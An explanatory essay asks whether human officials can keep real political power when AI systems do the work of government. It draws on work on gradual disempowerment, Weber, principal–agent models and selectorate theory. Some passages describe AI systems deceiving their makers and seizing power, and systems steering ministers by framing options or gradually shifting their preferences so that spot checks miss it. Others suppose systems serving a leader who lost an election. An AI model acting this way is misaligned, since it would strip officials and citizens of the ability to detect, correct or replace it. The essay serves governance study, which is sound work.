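# Can officials keep political power when AI systems do the work?

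## The claim that political power will keep humans in charge

Political power is the ability to make and enforce binding decisions for a society, which includes taxing, legislating, judging and commanding force. "Officials" here means everyone who holds this power, from elected ministers to rulers who took over in a coup. They have always exercised it through other people. Clerks assess taxes, lawyers draft bills, and soldiers and police enforce both. AI systems may come to do much of this work, along with most of the work in the economy that officials tax and regulate. Some researchers expect humans to lose their say over the direction of society if that happens. A common answer is that humans will remain in charge because they will still hold public office.

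The political check is the claim that human officials can use political power to keep an AI-run economy serving people. Many plans for sharing the gains from AI depend on it, because they need a government able and willing to collect the money and distribute it.

### When AI systems do most of the work

Economists call the extreme form of this development transformative AI. Lockwood and a co-author, writing on public finance, define it as machines that can perform essentially all economically valuable work. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates it with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., where robots replace the line workers and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) run the business side. The owner still has the company but does little except approve what the systems propose.

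AI systems could do similar work in government. A ministry, tax office or court registry mostly reads files, applies rules, drafts text and passes decisions along, and a system that can do office work for a hammer company can probably do a good deal of that too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, expects humans to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. It links this change to a wider loss of human influence. If so, the typical official would have both human staff and AI systems for some years, with the AI systems gradually doing more of the work.

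### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose control to AI in this way, without any coordinated bid for power. Most stories about losing control to AI instead involve a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its makers and seizes power.

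They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because none of them could thrive without human participation. Once machines offer a more competitive alternative, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who give in. As people participate less, institutions are under less pressure to respond to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to give its citizens representation.

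Kulveit and colleagues question whether people would notice the loss of control and stop it, because trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. People might try to protect their economic position through the state, but companies that profit from replacing them have both the motive and the money to shape policy and public opinion. The early stages may not look like trouble. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first politicians and firms to adopt AI advisers do well, which encourages their rivals to follow. Later in that scenario, a corporate board overrules its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes the political endpoint as a "techno-bureaucratic state" under AI government, effective but without democratic participation.

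80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and that some versions could be pleasant to live in. The claim is about who makes decisions, and people could lose that power while growing richer.

A related worry is that power will concentrate in one person or a small group, free of the checks others used to exercise. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, set out the case in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Anyone who wants to run a giant company or invade a country now needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need their cooperation. Hadshar expects some mixture of deliberate power grabs (including AI-enabled coups), growing economic dominance and damage to the public's ability to understand events, each making the others easier.

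The first worry is that possibly no human ends up with power, and the second is that a few humans have nearly all of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, treats this difference as decisive. The author accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence. But he or she guesses, without a model, that all humans losing power even after people have solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what they intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from systems that do not do what people intend. The author's reasoning, which is easier to test than the figure, is that the people at the top of states and companies would keep their positions and have good advice about how to protect them.

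### Why the argument turns to the state

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, whose author also co-wrote the original paper, reports a pattern in conversations about that paper. When told that automation will weaken people economically, listeners often answer that the state will redistribute. When told that the state may grow less responsive, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will constrain it. When culture is questioned, they return to economics or government. The author grants that each reply is reasonable on its own, but each depends on another institution that also relies less and less on people. This is one participant's impression, not a survey, and several commenters thought the lack of interest had a simpler explanation, which was that readers have little time and had not found the short version convincing. Still, the pattern shows that in these arguments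 the state is expected to stop the other losses of human influence.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that humans probably could not rely on owning the companies, robots and data centres, even though the profits would reach them whether or not they worked. He compared humanity's position with that of the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned almost all the capital, most of it farmland, and controlled the political system. The aristocracy seemed well placed to profit from an age that needed huge investments in canals, railways and factories. But within one or two centuries it had become politically minor or irrelevant, in many countries without violence.

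Millidge gives three reasons. The old owners were slow to move into new forms of wealth. Much of the growth came from new firms, some of which started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders could not buy a share of all of it. Owners also tend to know far less about a business than the people who run it. He expects that gap to widen when AI agents run the firms, and thinks humans could lose practical control well before they lose legal ownership.

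Millidge's central argument is that existing owners can't keep all the gains from growth, because they would have to extract the full value of every deal they make with newcomers. To do that, they would need to know what each deal is worth to the other side, which nobody knows in a fast-changing economy. Some value therefore goes to the newcomers, who in Millidge's scenario are AI agents trading on their own account, and they reinvest it. Suppose the owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round of investment. After *n* rounds they hold 0.99ⁿ of their original share, which falls to about half after 69 rounds. That takes about 69 years if there is one round a year, or less than six years if there is one a month. Millidge considers 1 percent far too low, because he thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of the value.

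The calculation concerns shares, so humans could still grow richer in absolute terms. It also assumes that AI agents can keep what they earn, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions. Competition may push people to let AI systems manage their money without supervision, but it is less clear why it would push them to let the systems own it. The aristocracy faced industrialists and workers with ambitions of their own, whereas aligned AI systems, which would reliably do what their owners intended, would not be trying to build their own fortunes.

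However, the law determines whether an AI system may own property and how its income is taxed. The notes suggest that humans could easily tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Even a small levy on AI systems' holdings would limit the leakage. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of the economy and lose 1 percent of it each round, while the state transfers a fraction *t* of AI systems' holdings to them. The human share settles where the loss, 0.01*h*, equals the gain, *t*(1 − *h*). A levy of 1 percent stops the decline at one half, and a levy of 4 percent stops it at four fifths. The outcome then depends much less on initial ownership than on whether somebody can impose the levy and keep it in force.

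Economists who expect humans to go on owning the capital reach the same conclusion. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that in a fully automated and more stable world, unless the rich become unusually generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the proceeds. They point out that under a universal basic income, citizens control the capital only through their votes for policymakers, who can tax and regulate the firms.

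Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power. He points to the growth of the welfare state and of state power generally, and thinks a large surplus could well reach people who no longer work. But in his own analogy, the aristocracy held the political system as well as the land and still lost its position. Holding political office at the start of such a change therefore doesn't guarantee keeping the power that is supposed to come with it.

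### The political check in four premises

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* claims that the humans with formal power over the state will keep their power. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and still hold formal authority, though they no longer have effective influence.

- Formal authority is the recognised right to decide.
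- Effective control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's own informed judgement.
- Dependence is a state in which an official cannot do the job without a given system, person or company, and could replace it only at great cost.
- Steering is shaping an official's decisions, on purpose or not, through what the official hears, which options the official sees and what the official is able to carry out.

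With these terms the political check breaks down into four premises:

1. The state keeps the final say over property and force.
2. Humans hold the offices of the state.
3. Those humans can judge for themselves and can get others to carry out their orders.
4. They have reason to use their power for people in general.

If the state has the final say and humans hold its offices, then humans have formal authority. To have effective control, those officials must also be able to judge and act. Even then, a small group could fully control the country and ignore its population, so the argument also needs a premise about motives.

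For the state to keep the final say over property, its courts must be able to enforce a judgment against the richest owner in the country, and its tax office must be able to find that owner's assets. Lockwood and a co-author note that advanced economies now raise most of their revenue from labour income, a base that may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. A replacement tax would have to fall on capital or on AI itself, and it would have to be one that owners could not escape by moving. Trammell and Patel's tax is global, so it would also require agreement among states. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI, argues that the law has to pass before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The state would also need an army and police that answer to it and that no company, faction or AI system could defeat.

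Keeping humans in office requires much less. The law has to reserve the posts for humans, and it has to remain in force and be obeyed. One human dictator would satisfy this, and so would a parliament whose members read out whatever an AI system wrote for them. Hadshar sketches a future United States in which elections continue and humans hold every office, but parties pick their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates who emerge approve of what those companies do.

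To judge for themselves, officials need information from more than one source, enough understanding to recognise bad advice, and the freedom to reject advice without severe consequences. They also need a workforce, human or artificial, that carries out their orders, and some way to find out whether it did. 80,000 Hours gives an example of how officials could lose both their judgment and their control, in which they realise that they do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do. Taking advice from a machine is not in itself such a loss. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as neither inherently a problem nor proof that a person has lost power, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* welcomes politicians relying on AI systems to decide what to legislate and how to write it, provided the systems are well aligned. These politicians would still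 need some way to tell whether the systems are well aligned.

The premise about motives requires officials to have at least one reason to serve the public even when the public's labour is worth little. Elections, law, conscience or fear of revolt could provide one, but the older reason, that rulers needed their people's work and taxes, would be weaker. Trammell and Ho report a common worry that a basic income would rest on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps supporting people it no longer needs and firms keep obeying the state. They think this may be too fatalistic, because practically every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. But many other people in those countries still work, pay taxes and can strike, whereas the political check has to hold when hardly anyone does.

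## The right to decide and the ability to decide

People doubted that rulers could judge for themselves and get others to carry out their orders long before computers existed. In *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968), written in the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern government as the work of trained, full-time civil servants who follow general rules and keep written files. The political masters they serve usually have no such training. Weber compared such a master to a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this held for any master, whether a parliament, an aristocratic council, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or a people that can vote in referendums.

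Civil servants also widen the gap by keeping what they know to themselves. Diplomats and generals often have good reasons for secrecy, but Weber thought the habit went far beyond such cases. He described bureaucracies resisting parliament's attempts to collect its own information, because parliament is weaker when it is badly informed.

Weber's most striking example is Frederick the Great, the absolute ruler of eighteenth-century Prussia. Frederick issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his civil servants ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one way worse off than a constitutional king, because he learned about the country only from the civil service and couldn't compare its reports with public criticism.

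Weber did not conclude that experts always rule. He argued that being indispensable doesn't by itself give a group power, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had none. So a government's dependence on its civil servants, or on its AI systems, doesn't show that they control it. Rulers could also limit their experts' power. Some made their experts argue in council, so that each kept the others in check. A monarch with plenty of ambitious candidates waiting for promotion could easily replace a civil servant who caused trouble.

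A ruler could not replace the whole civil service, because nobody else could do its work. But civil servants would work for almost anyone who took over the top posts, including an invading army. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, spent years making his ministers completely dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they kept working as before.

### Approving without looking

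Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's observation into an economic model. They distinguish formal authority from "real authority", or effective control. Their examples include shareholders with limited control over their directors, and a president who actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent who works for her, such as a minister and her department. They can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would do serious damage, so neither wants to choose at random. The minister's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The department's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, *α* is the probability that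 both prefer the same project, and when they don't, the department's favourite is worth nothing to her.

The minister learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the department does so with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

- If the minister knows, she chooses her own favourite, whatever the department proposes.
- If only the department knows, it proposes its favourite and she approves it.
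- If neither knows, nothing happens and she gets zero.

Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The department in effect decides in (1 − *E*)·*e* of cases. The minister could refuse its proposal in any of them, but she has no better idea, and on average the proposal is worth more than doing nothing. Her right to overrule the department is useless in these cases because she doesn't know when to use it.

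This result assumes that the department's preferred option never harms the minister. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals could do harm, an uninformed principal could still use her authority by refusing to sign until the agent showed, with evidence she could check, that the proposal was not one of them. A minister who knows little about a subject therefore still has some power, provided that she can verify what she hears.

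In this model, a sensible minister may also choose to know little. She gets *B* if she investigates successfully and can expect *αeB* otherwise, so knowing is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her. The more capable and trustworthy the department is, the less she gains by investigating. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that an urgent decision leaves little time for checking. If *α* is high enough and time is short enough, her best course is to approve without checking.

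Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, theories of this kind largely predate modern AI. Most of their model still applies to AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats a government and its AI systems as principal and agent even though the systems have no intentions, because biased training data, design errors or badly defined objectives can still lead to outputs that depart from the government's goals. The model doesn't depend on why a proposal suits the agent better than the minister, since *α* measures only how good the proposals are for her.

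The model's case for looking less closely at an agent's work applies less well to AI systems. In the model, a human agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, so the boss sometimes gains by looking less closely. There is no obvious reason why an AI system would work less hard because the minister had read the file, so she would have one less good reason to hold back from checking its work.

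But reading the file may not be enough. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers still sign off every decision. In their model, a minister who knows the projects can pick any of them. In practice, she might carefully study a list of four options and never learn of a fifth that she would have preferred.

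### A minister with staff and a minister with an AI system

As an invented example, let *B* be 1 and *α* be 0.9. With human staff, the minister understands six cases in ten (*E* = 0.6) and her staff understand seven in ten (*e* = 0.7). Her payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.852. She then brings in an AI system that understands 95 percent of cases and reads much less herself, so *e* rises to 0.95 and *E* falls to 0.1. Her payoff is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.87. The table also shows what happens if *α* later falls to 0.5.

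| Who does the work | *α* | Minister decides | Staff or system decides | No decision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.9 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.852 |
| AI system | 0.9 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 0.870 |
| Human staff | 0.5 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.740 |
| AI system | 0.5 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 0.528 |

While *α* stays at 0.9, the minister gets slightly better results, leaves fewer cases undecided and saves most of the time she used to spend on files. It also makes sense for her to read less, because the value of knowing a case herself has dropped from 0.37 to 0.145. Ignoring the time saved, the system is the better choice as long as *α* is above about 0.87. If the time is worth 0.1 to her, that threshold falls to about 0.70. A minister can therefore have good reason to use a system she knows is less loyal than her staff.

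The minister is worse off if *α* falls and she doesn't notice. A supplier's update could cause this, or a change in her own priorities that never reaches the system. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers her payoff by 0.112 with human staff and by 0.342 with the AI system. The loss is about three times as large because she now relies on the agent's judgement in about three times as many cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a fall can't go unnoticed, because the principal knows *α* and chooses her effort accordingly. If the minister knew about the fall, reading the files would be worth 0.525 to her and she would go back to them. She could also return to her human staff, if they still worked there. The model also rules out proposals that harm her. If they were possible and she kept approving them, her average payoff would turn negative once *α* fell below about −0.12 with the AI system, or below −2.1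 with human staff.

A minister who has handed over most of the work can still monitor it fairly well. Suppose she takes 100 decisions a year and understands ten of them herself, so she can compare her own choice with the system's proposal in those ten. She should disagree with it about once when *α* is 0.9 and about five times when *α* is 0.5. If she orders an investigation whenever she disagrees four or more times in a year, she will do so needlessly in about 1 percent of years when *α* is still 0.9, and will catch a fall to 0.5 about 83 percent of the time.

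But this only works if she picks the ten cases at random and learns about them from somewhere other than the system. If the system's own briefing is her only source, she will probably agree with its proposal whatever *α* is. Spot checks are also likely to miss rare but important departures. If a system's advice were sound on 99 decisions and badly wrong on the appointment of an army commander, the minister would have a one in ten chance of studying that case.

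### Does the system's gain have to be the minister's loss?

In the example, the system's share of decisions rises from zero to 85.5 percent, and the minister is better off. A distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) helps explain this. Power *over* someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power *to* do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer and grows rich gains power to do things, as do the patients who recover, and nobody has to lose power as a result.

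Bales, a philosopher, uses the distinction against a quick argument about AI takeover. The argument is that AI systems will gain power and humans will therefore lose it, because when one party gains power another loses it. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. These resources give AI systems power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing any. So the conclusion doesn't follow, although it may still be true for other reasons.

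Even power over others doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He calls illegitimate power over someone domination, and domination does mean that one party's gain is another's loss. He also describes how AI systems could leave humans worse off without giving them any orders, by taking scarce resources or by changing the world in ways that make human lives harder. He thinks the most extreme outcomes depend on strong assumptions, such as AI systems having goals so large that no amount of resources would satisfy them, and he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

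Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets aside the slower case in which the world becomes too complex for people to understand and shape. The distinction is still useful in that case, since it rules out any argument that officials must be losing control simply because AI systems do more of the work of government. One would have to show that the systems, or the people behind them, can get officials to do things they would otherwise reject.

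People disagree about when that counts as a loss. On one view that Bales discusses, a person is already dominated if somebody has the unaccountable ability to control them, even if nobody ever uses it. Others would deny that an unused ability disempowers anyone, and Bales concentrates on cases in which AI systems exercise their power. The unused ability matters a good deal for the political check, because the check is supposed to protect people when interests diverge. A minister who could not resist a bad proposal has already lost that protection, even if every proposal so far has been good.

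*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase humans' effective control of their situation. It holds that what matters is whether the decisions are good for humans, or what humans would have wanted. By that standard, the minister gained control when her payoff rose from 0.852 to 0.87. Whether anyone can build advisers that deserve such trust is a separate dispute. Even if they can, the payoff measures how well the arrangement serves her now, and two ministers with the same payoff could differ greatly in what they could do if the arrangement stopped serving them.

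Bales also mentions in a footnote that one can exercise power by shaping what others believe and want. This would defeat the spot checks, because if a system gradually changed the minister's preferences to match its own, she would disagree with it less and less, and *α* would appear to rise.

### Telling delegation from loss of control

An official who has delegated a task still has the right to take it back. The ability to do so depends on whether the official can notice a bad decision, reverse it, and replace whoever made it.

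Even a well-informed official can miss a bad decision if she has too little time to review it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that routine approval without real scrutiny gives little protection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. It also borrows the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in skill, experience and rank can stop people from pointing out an error. A minister outranks her AI system, but she may know so much less about the subject that she hesitates to question it.

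Reversing a decision usually takes some trouble. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can step in afterwards. She does so only when the mistake is worse than the trouble of correcting it. Their political example is a president whose authority others can take away only by impeachment. As reversal gets harder, officials have to tolerate larger mistakes, even though their legal powers stay the same. They also need someone willing to carry out the new order, which Frederick lacked.

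Being able to replace an agent matters when it keeps making bad decisions. A credible replacement may also keep a human agent honest, as Weber's candidates for promotion did. Replacing an agent requires another person or system that can do the work, and enough time to make the change.

A patient on the operating table fails on all three counts. She can't see what the surgeon is doing, stop him or call in somebody else, and some operations can't be undone. Yet hardly anyone would say that she has lost control of her life. She agreed to one operation, and when she wakes up in a few hours she can get a second opinion, change surgeons or go to court. Hospitals and licensing bodies also monitor the surgeon, and they don't depend on his account of what happened. Her case suggests judging control by the whole relationship over time, including what others can do on her behalf. A head of government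 has no licensing body, so courts, auditors, parliament and the press have to do that job. They do it less well if they rely on the same AI system as the government.

Shareholders have little say in how managers run a company. They have formal authority over only a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. They can read the accounts and watch the share price, but someone who owns a thousandth of the shares gets only a thousandth of the benefit of investigating further, so each has reason to leave that to the others. They can still replace the managers through a takeover or a contest for shareholders' votes, though this may involve paying a premium for the shares or a large sum to the departing managers. They can also sell their shares, an option for which officials have no equivalent.

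A minister is in a stronger position with her civil service, at least in a country with a free press. Opponents, journalists, businesses and rival departments will tell her about mistakes that her own department would rather hide. She can overrule most decisions and move a civil servant who obstructs her. She can't replace the whole service, and Weber expected chaos if it stopped working. But its many members disagree, compete for promotion and sometimes complain about each other, so she can use some of them to check the rest.

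The minister with the AI system still has the legal right to reverse its decisions and switch it off. Her ability to notice a bad decision depends on her few spot checks and on how independent her information is. Her ability to replace the system depends on what has happened to her former staff and whether another system could take over. If both abilities are in doubt, she is in a worse position than the minister with a civil service, even in years when she gets better results.

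### In the King's name

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* claims that people with formal power would keep it if AI systems were aligned. In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why formal power should go on turning into real power. His counterexample was the British monarch, who has kept formal authority for centuries and in whose name a great many things in the United Kingdom still happen.

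Kulveit gave the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example. He traced it back through earlier customs-collecting bodies to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The office still carries the King's title, but he has hardly any say in what it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit thinks the same could happen to human income in an AI-run economy, with systems collecting it in people's names while people have little influence over how it is used.

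He also asked whom the government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, he expects that no human will have real power and people will merely approve what the systems do. If they serve a particular person, such as the US president, he thinks the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Kulveit assumes that the systems will serve institutions, because he thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation is often more its servant than its master.

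The post's author responded by asking what would make the systems serve the state against its leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. The author also asked why systems that did serve the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting the population.

The last of these is a fair reply to the fear that people would be harmed, but it doesn't address the loss of control, since a state can protect people who have no say in how it is run. Kulveit's two options also leave out an arrangement close to the present one, in which the systems obey whoever holds an office, within legal limits, as civil servants are supposed to. This arrangement would keep humans in control only if courts and parliaments could detect when a system had exceeded those limits and stop it.

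Another commenter disputed the claim that English kings lost power too gradually for anyone to notice. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II defied it and lost his throne to a successor who accepted much narrower powers. Later kings gave up most of their remaining power after revolutions in America and France showed them what could happen if they didn't. On this reading, the proper comparison is with AI systems seizing some countries by force, after which other countries surrender peacefully to their own AI systems. Another comment added that medieval kings never had the power they claimed, because they depended on wealthy landowners and nobles who could remove them.

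The objection limits what the example can prove. The monarchy shows that formal authority can last for centuries after effective control has gone, so the survival of human offices would be poor evidence that humans were still in control. It doesn't show that rulers lose control without realising it. The King can read about a bad law in the newspaper, but long-standing conventions bar him from refusing to sign it or from choosing a prime minister whom the House of Commons doesn't support. The minister with the AI system has the opposite problem. She is free to reverse its decisions or replace it whenever she likes, but she may not know when she should.

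Weber describes a quieter change that is closer to the minister's case. Under constitutional government, a prime minister came to head the civil service, and everything had to go through him before it reached the monarch. This control put the monarch largely under his guidance, without anyone having to defeat the monarch.

The question of why leaders wouldn't see the change coming therefore has two possible answers. They might learn about it only through the systems that are replacing their judgement. Or, like Charles I, they might see it clearly and give the right orders, but have too few people willing to fight for them.

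## Why rulers have needed people, and what changes if they do not

Charles I needed soldiers to fight Parliament and money to pay them, and the people who could supply them could also refuse. Because rulers have needed other people, they have had a reason to look after at least some of the public, even if they didn't care about them. The political check depends on officials continuing to look after the public even when AI systems do the state's work and produce its revenue.

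### Taxes, soldiers and willing citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state's dependence on its people may do more than elections to make the state serve them. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to the state's need for its citizens' resources. A government competing with its neighbours needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so it had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that even tax collection relies mostly on people paying voluntarily. A state can punish a few people for refusing to pay, but it would struggle to punish most of the population.

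A state can depend on its people and still oppress them. The Soviet Union relied on mass labour and a mass army and remained a dictatorship for about seventy years. People gain influence when a ruler needs their work and they can withhold it, for example by striking, emigrating, hiding income or refusing an order. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have done terrible things while they needed people. They argue that a state which failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse, and that this limit might not apply to a state run by AI systems.

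Armies and police forces restrain a government in two ways. First, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, so it has to keep them content and can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Second, individual soldiers or whole units may refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a state predict and stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government, which would take away revolt as the public's last resort.

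Civil servants and judges also decide how strictly to apply the law, and some of them soften harsh rules. AI systems that draft and interpret legislation would reduce this discretion, and they might also produce laws too complicated for people to understand without an AI system's help. Citizens who can't understand the rules will find it hard to show that the state has broken them.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate all of this work. Their rivals may do it first, AI systems may be cheaper than staff, and systems that work as intended don't take bribes, build up their own power or object to orders on principle. Such systems would appeal to an honest minister fighting corruption as much as to a dictator.

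### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is an attempt to predict how well a leader will treat the public from the number of people the leader must keep happy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine the size of the coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the coalition a few powerful people among them.

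Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and contracts for friends, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs only ten supporters, they will prefer to split the cash and get $100 each, but 100 supporters would get only $10 each and will prefer the public good. The rest of the population gets the public good only if she needs more than 50 supporters, because each supporter's share of the cash is then less than $20.

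Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 officers, tax collectors and party organisers, and pays each of them 5,000 a year, or 50 million in total. If the same money could give every citizen clean water worth 6,000 a year to each person, his supporters would rather have the water, and everyone else would get it too. Now suppose he needs only 100 supporters. Paying them 5,000 each costs him 0.5 million, so he can easily pay them more than the water is worth to them, and he no longer has any reason to provide it.

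This arithmetic overstates his savings because it treats the price of a supporter as fixed. A rival hoping to take over the 50 million could offer each of the 100 supporters up to 500,000 to change sides. The ruler is protected because the rival can't credibly promise to keep paying them. Once in power, the rival will choose his own long-term coalition from the whole selectorate, and a supporter who helped him has only a *W*/*S* chance of being in it.

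A simplified version of the model, with private rewards only, shows how much this protection is worth. A supporter who stays loyal receives *z* every year. One who defects receives an equal share of the whole budget once, and after that receives *z* with probability *W*/*S*. If supporters value next year's reward at a fraction *δ* of this year's, the ruler has to spend at least this share of his budget on them:

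(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δW*/*S*).

With *δ* at 0.9, the ruler has to spend about 18 percent of the budget when half of the selectorate is in the coalition, and about 10 percent when only one person in a hundred is. The few remaining supporters may each become very rich, but the ruler still gains because they are easy to replace and therefore loyal, and because he can stop paying for things that benefit everyone.

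When software takes over the supporters' work, the effect on *W*, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, depends on why the ruler needed them. A tax collector who mattered only for collecting taxes drops out of the coalition, but a voter stays in it as long as somebody enforces the election result. Election results are enforced partly because people expect civil servants, soldiers and police to refuse to work for a president who lost and tried to stay. If AI systems would keep working for that president, the real coalition has shrunk even though the constitution still requires a majority of votes.

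The theory also assumes that leaders want to stay in office and to control as much money as possible. Some care about other things, and could be generous at little expense if they had enough money. If automation raised government revenue a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, a ruler could fund today's public services with one percent of that revenue. Many people might live well under such a ruler, but they would have no way to make the next one keep funding those services.

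### What oil revenue did to governments

No state has yet funded itself mainly by taxing AI, but some have funded themselves with oil. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it gets much of its revenue from foreigners, usually by selling them natural resources, and only a small part of its population works to produce that revenue. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its people, and *Position* makes the same comparison when it argues for a tax on AI.

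*Position* also claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the research on those states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) asked why the high-income countries of the Arab Middle East had not become democratic, when rising incomes usually go with democracy. He cited case studies in which the Saudi and Libyan governments spent oil money in ways that reduced pressure for democracy. In these cases, people received benefits but still had little say in government.

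Ross, a political scientist, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how that reliance related to the country's democracy score five years later. The estimate allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich industrialised countries), the country's earlier democracy score and events that affected all countries in a given year.

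Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross estimates that a country as reliant on them as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference supports the argument about rulers' dependence on people. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and its income goes mostly to private producers, while the state captures much of the income from mining and drilling.

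Three mechanisms could explain the result, and Ross found at least limited support for each:

- Governments with oil money can tax people less and spend more on patronage, so people demand less accountability.
- They can pay for stronger internal security forces.
- Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually help democracy along.

The evidence for a link between taxes and representation is mixed. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had led to revolts but rarely to demands that governments account for the money. But Ross also cites a study of Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers became less accountable to the traditional merchant class after the discovery of oil.

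Whether oil causes autocracy is disputed. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past instead of with other countries. Oil-rich countries may therefore have been less democratic for other lasting reasons, such as their colonial history. But this result doesn't show that oil is harmless, because twenty-seven years may be too short to detect a slow effect, especially in countries whose reliance on oil hardly changed. The effect of oil also fell by about 60 percent, though it stayed significant, when Ross allowed for whatever else the countries of the Arabian Peninsula have in common.

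Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, looked more closely at when such revenue does harm. They extended selectorate theory to cover a ruler who also faces a possible revolution. The government's revenue in their model is

*R* + *N·τ·f*(*g*),

where *R* is revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil income or foreign aid. The second part is tax revenue, which depends on the number of residents *N*, the tax rate *τ* and how much each resident produces, *f*(*g*). People produce more when the state provides more public goods, *g*. Some of these goods, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also help people organise against the government.

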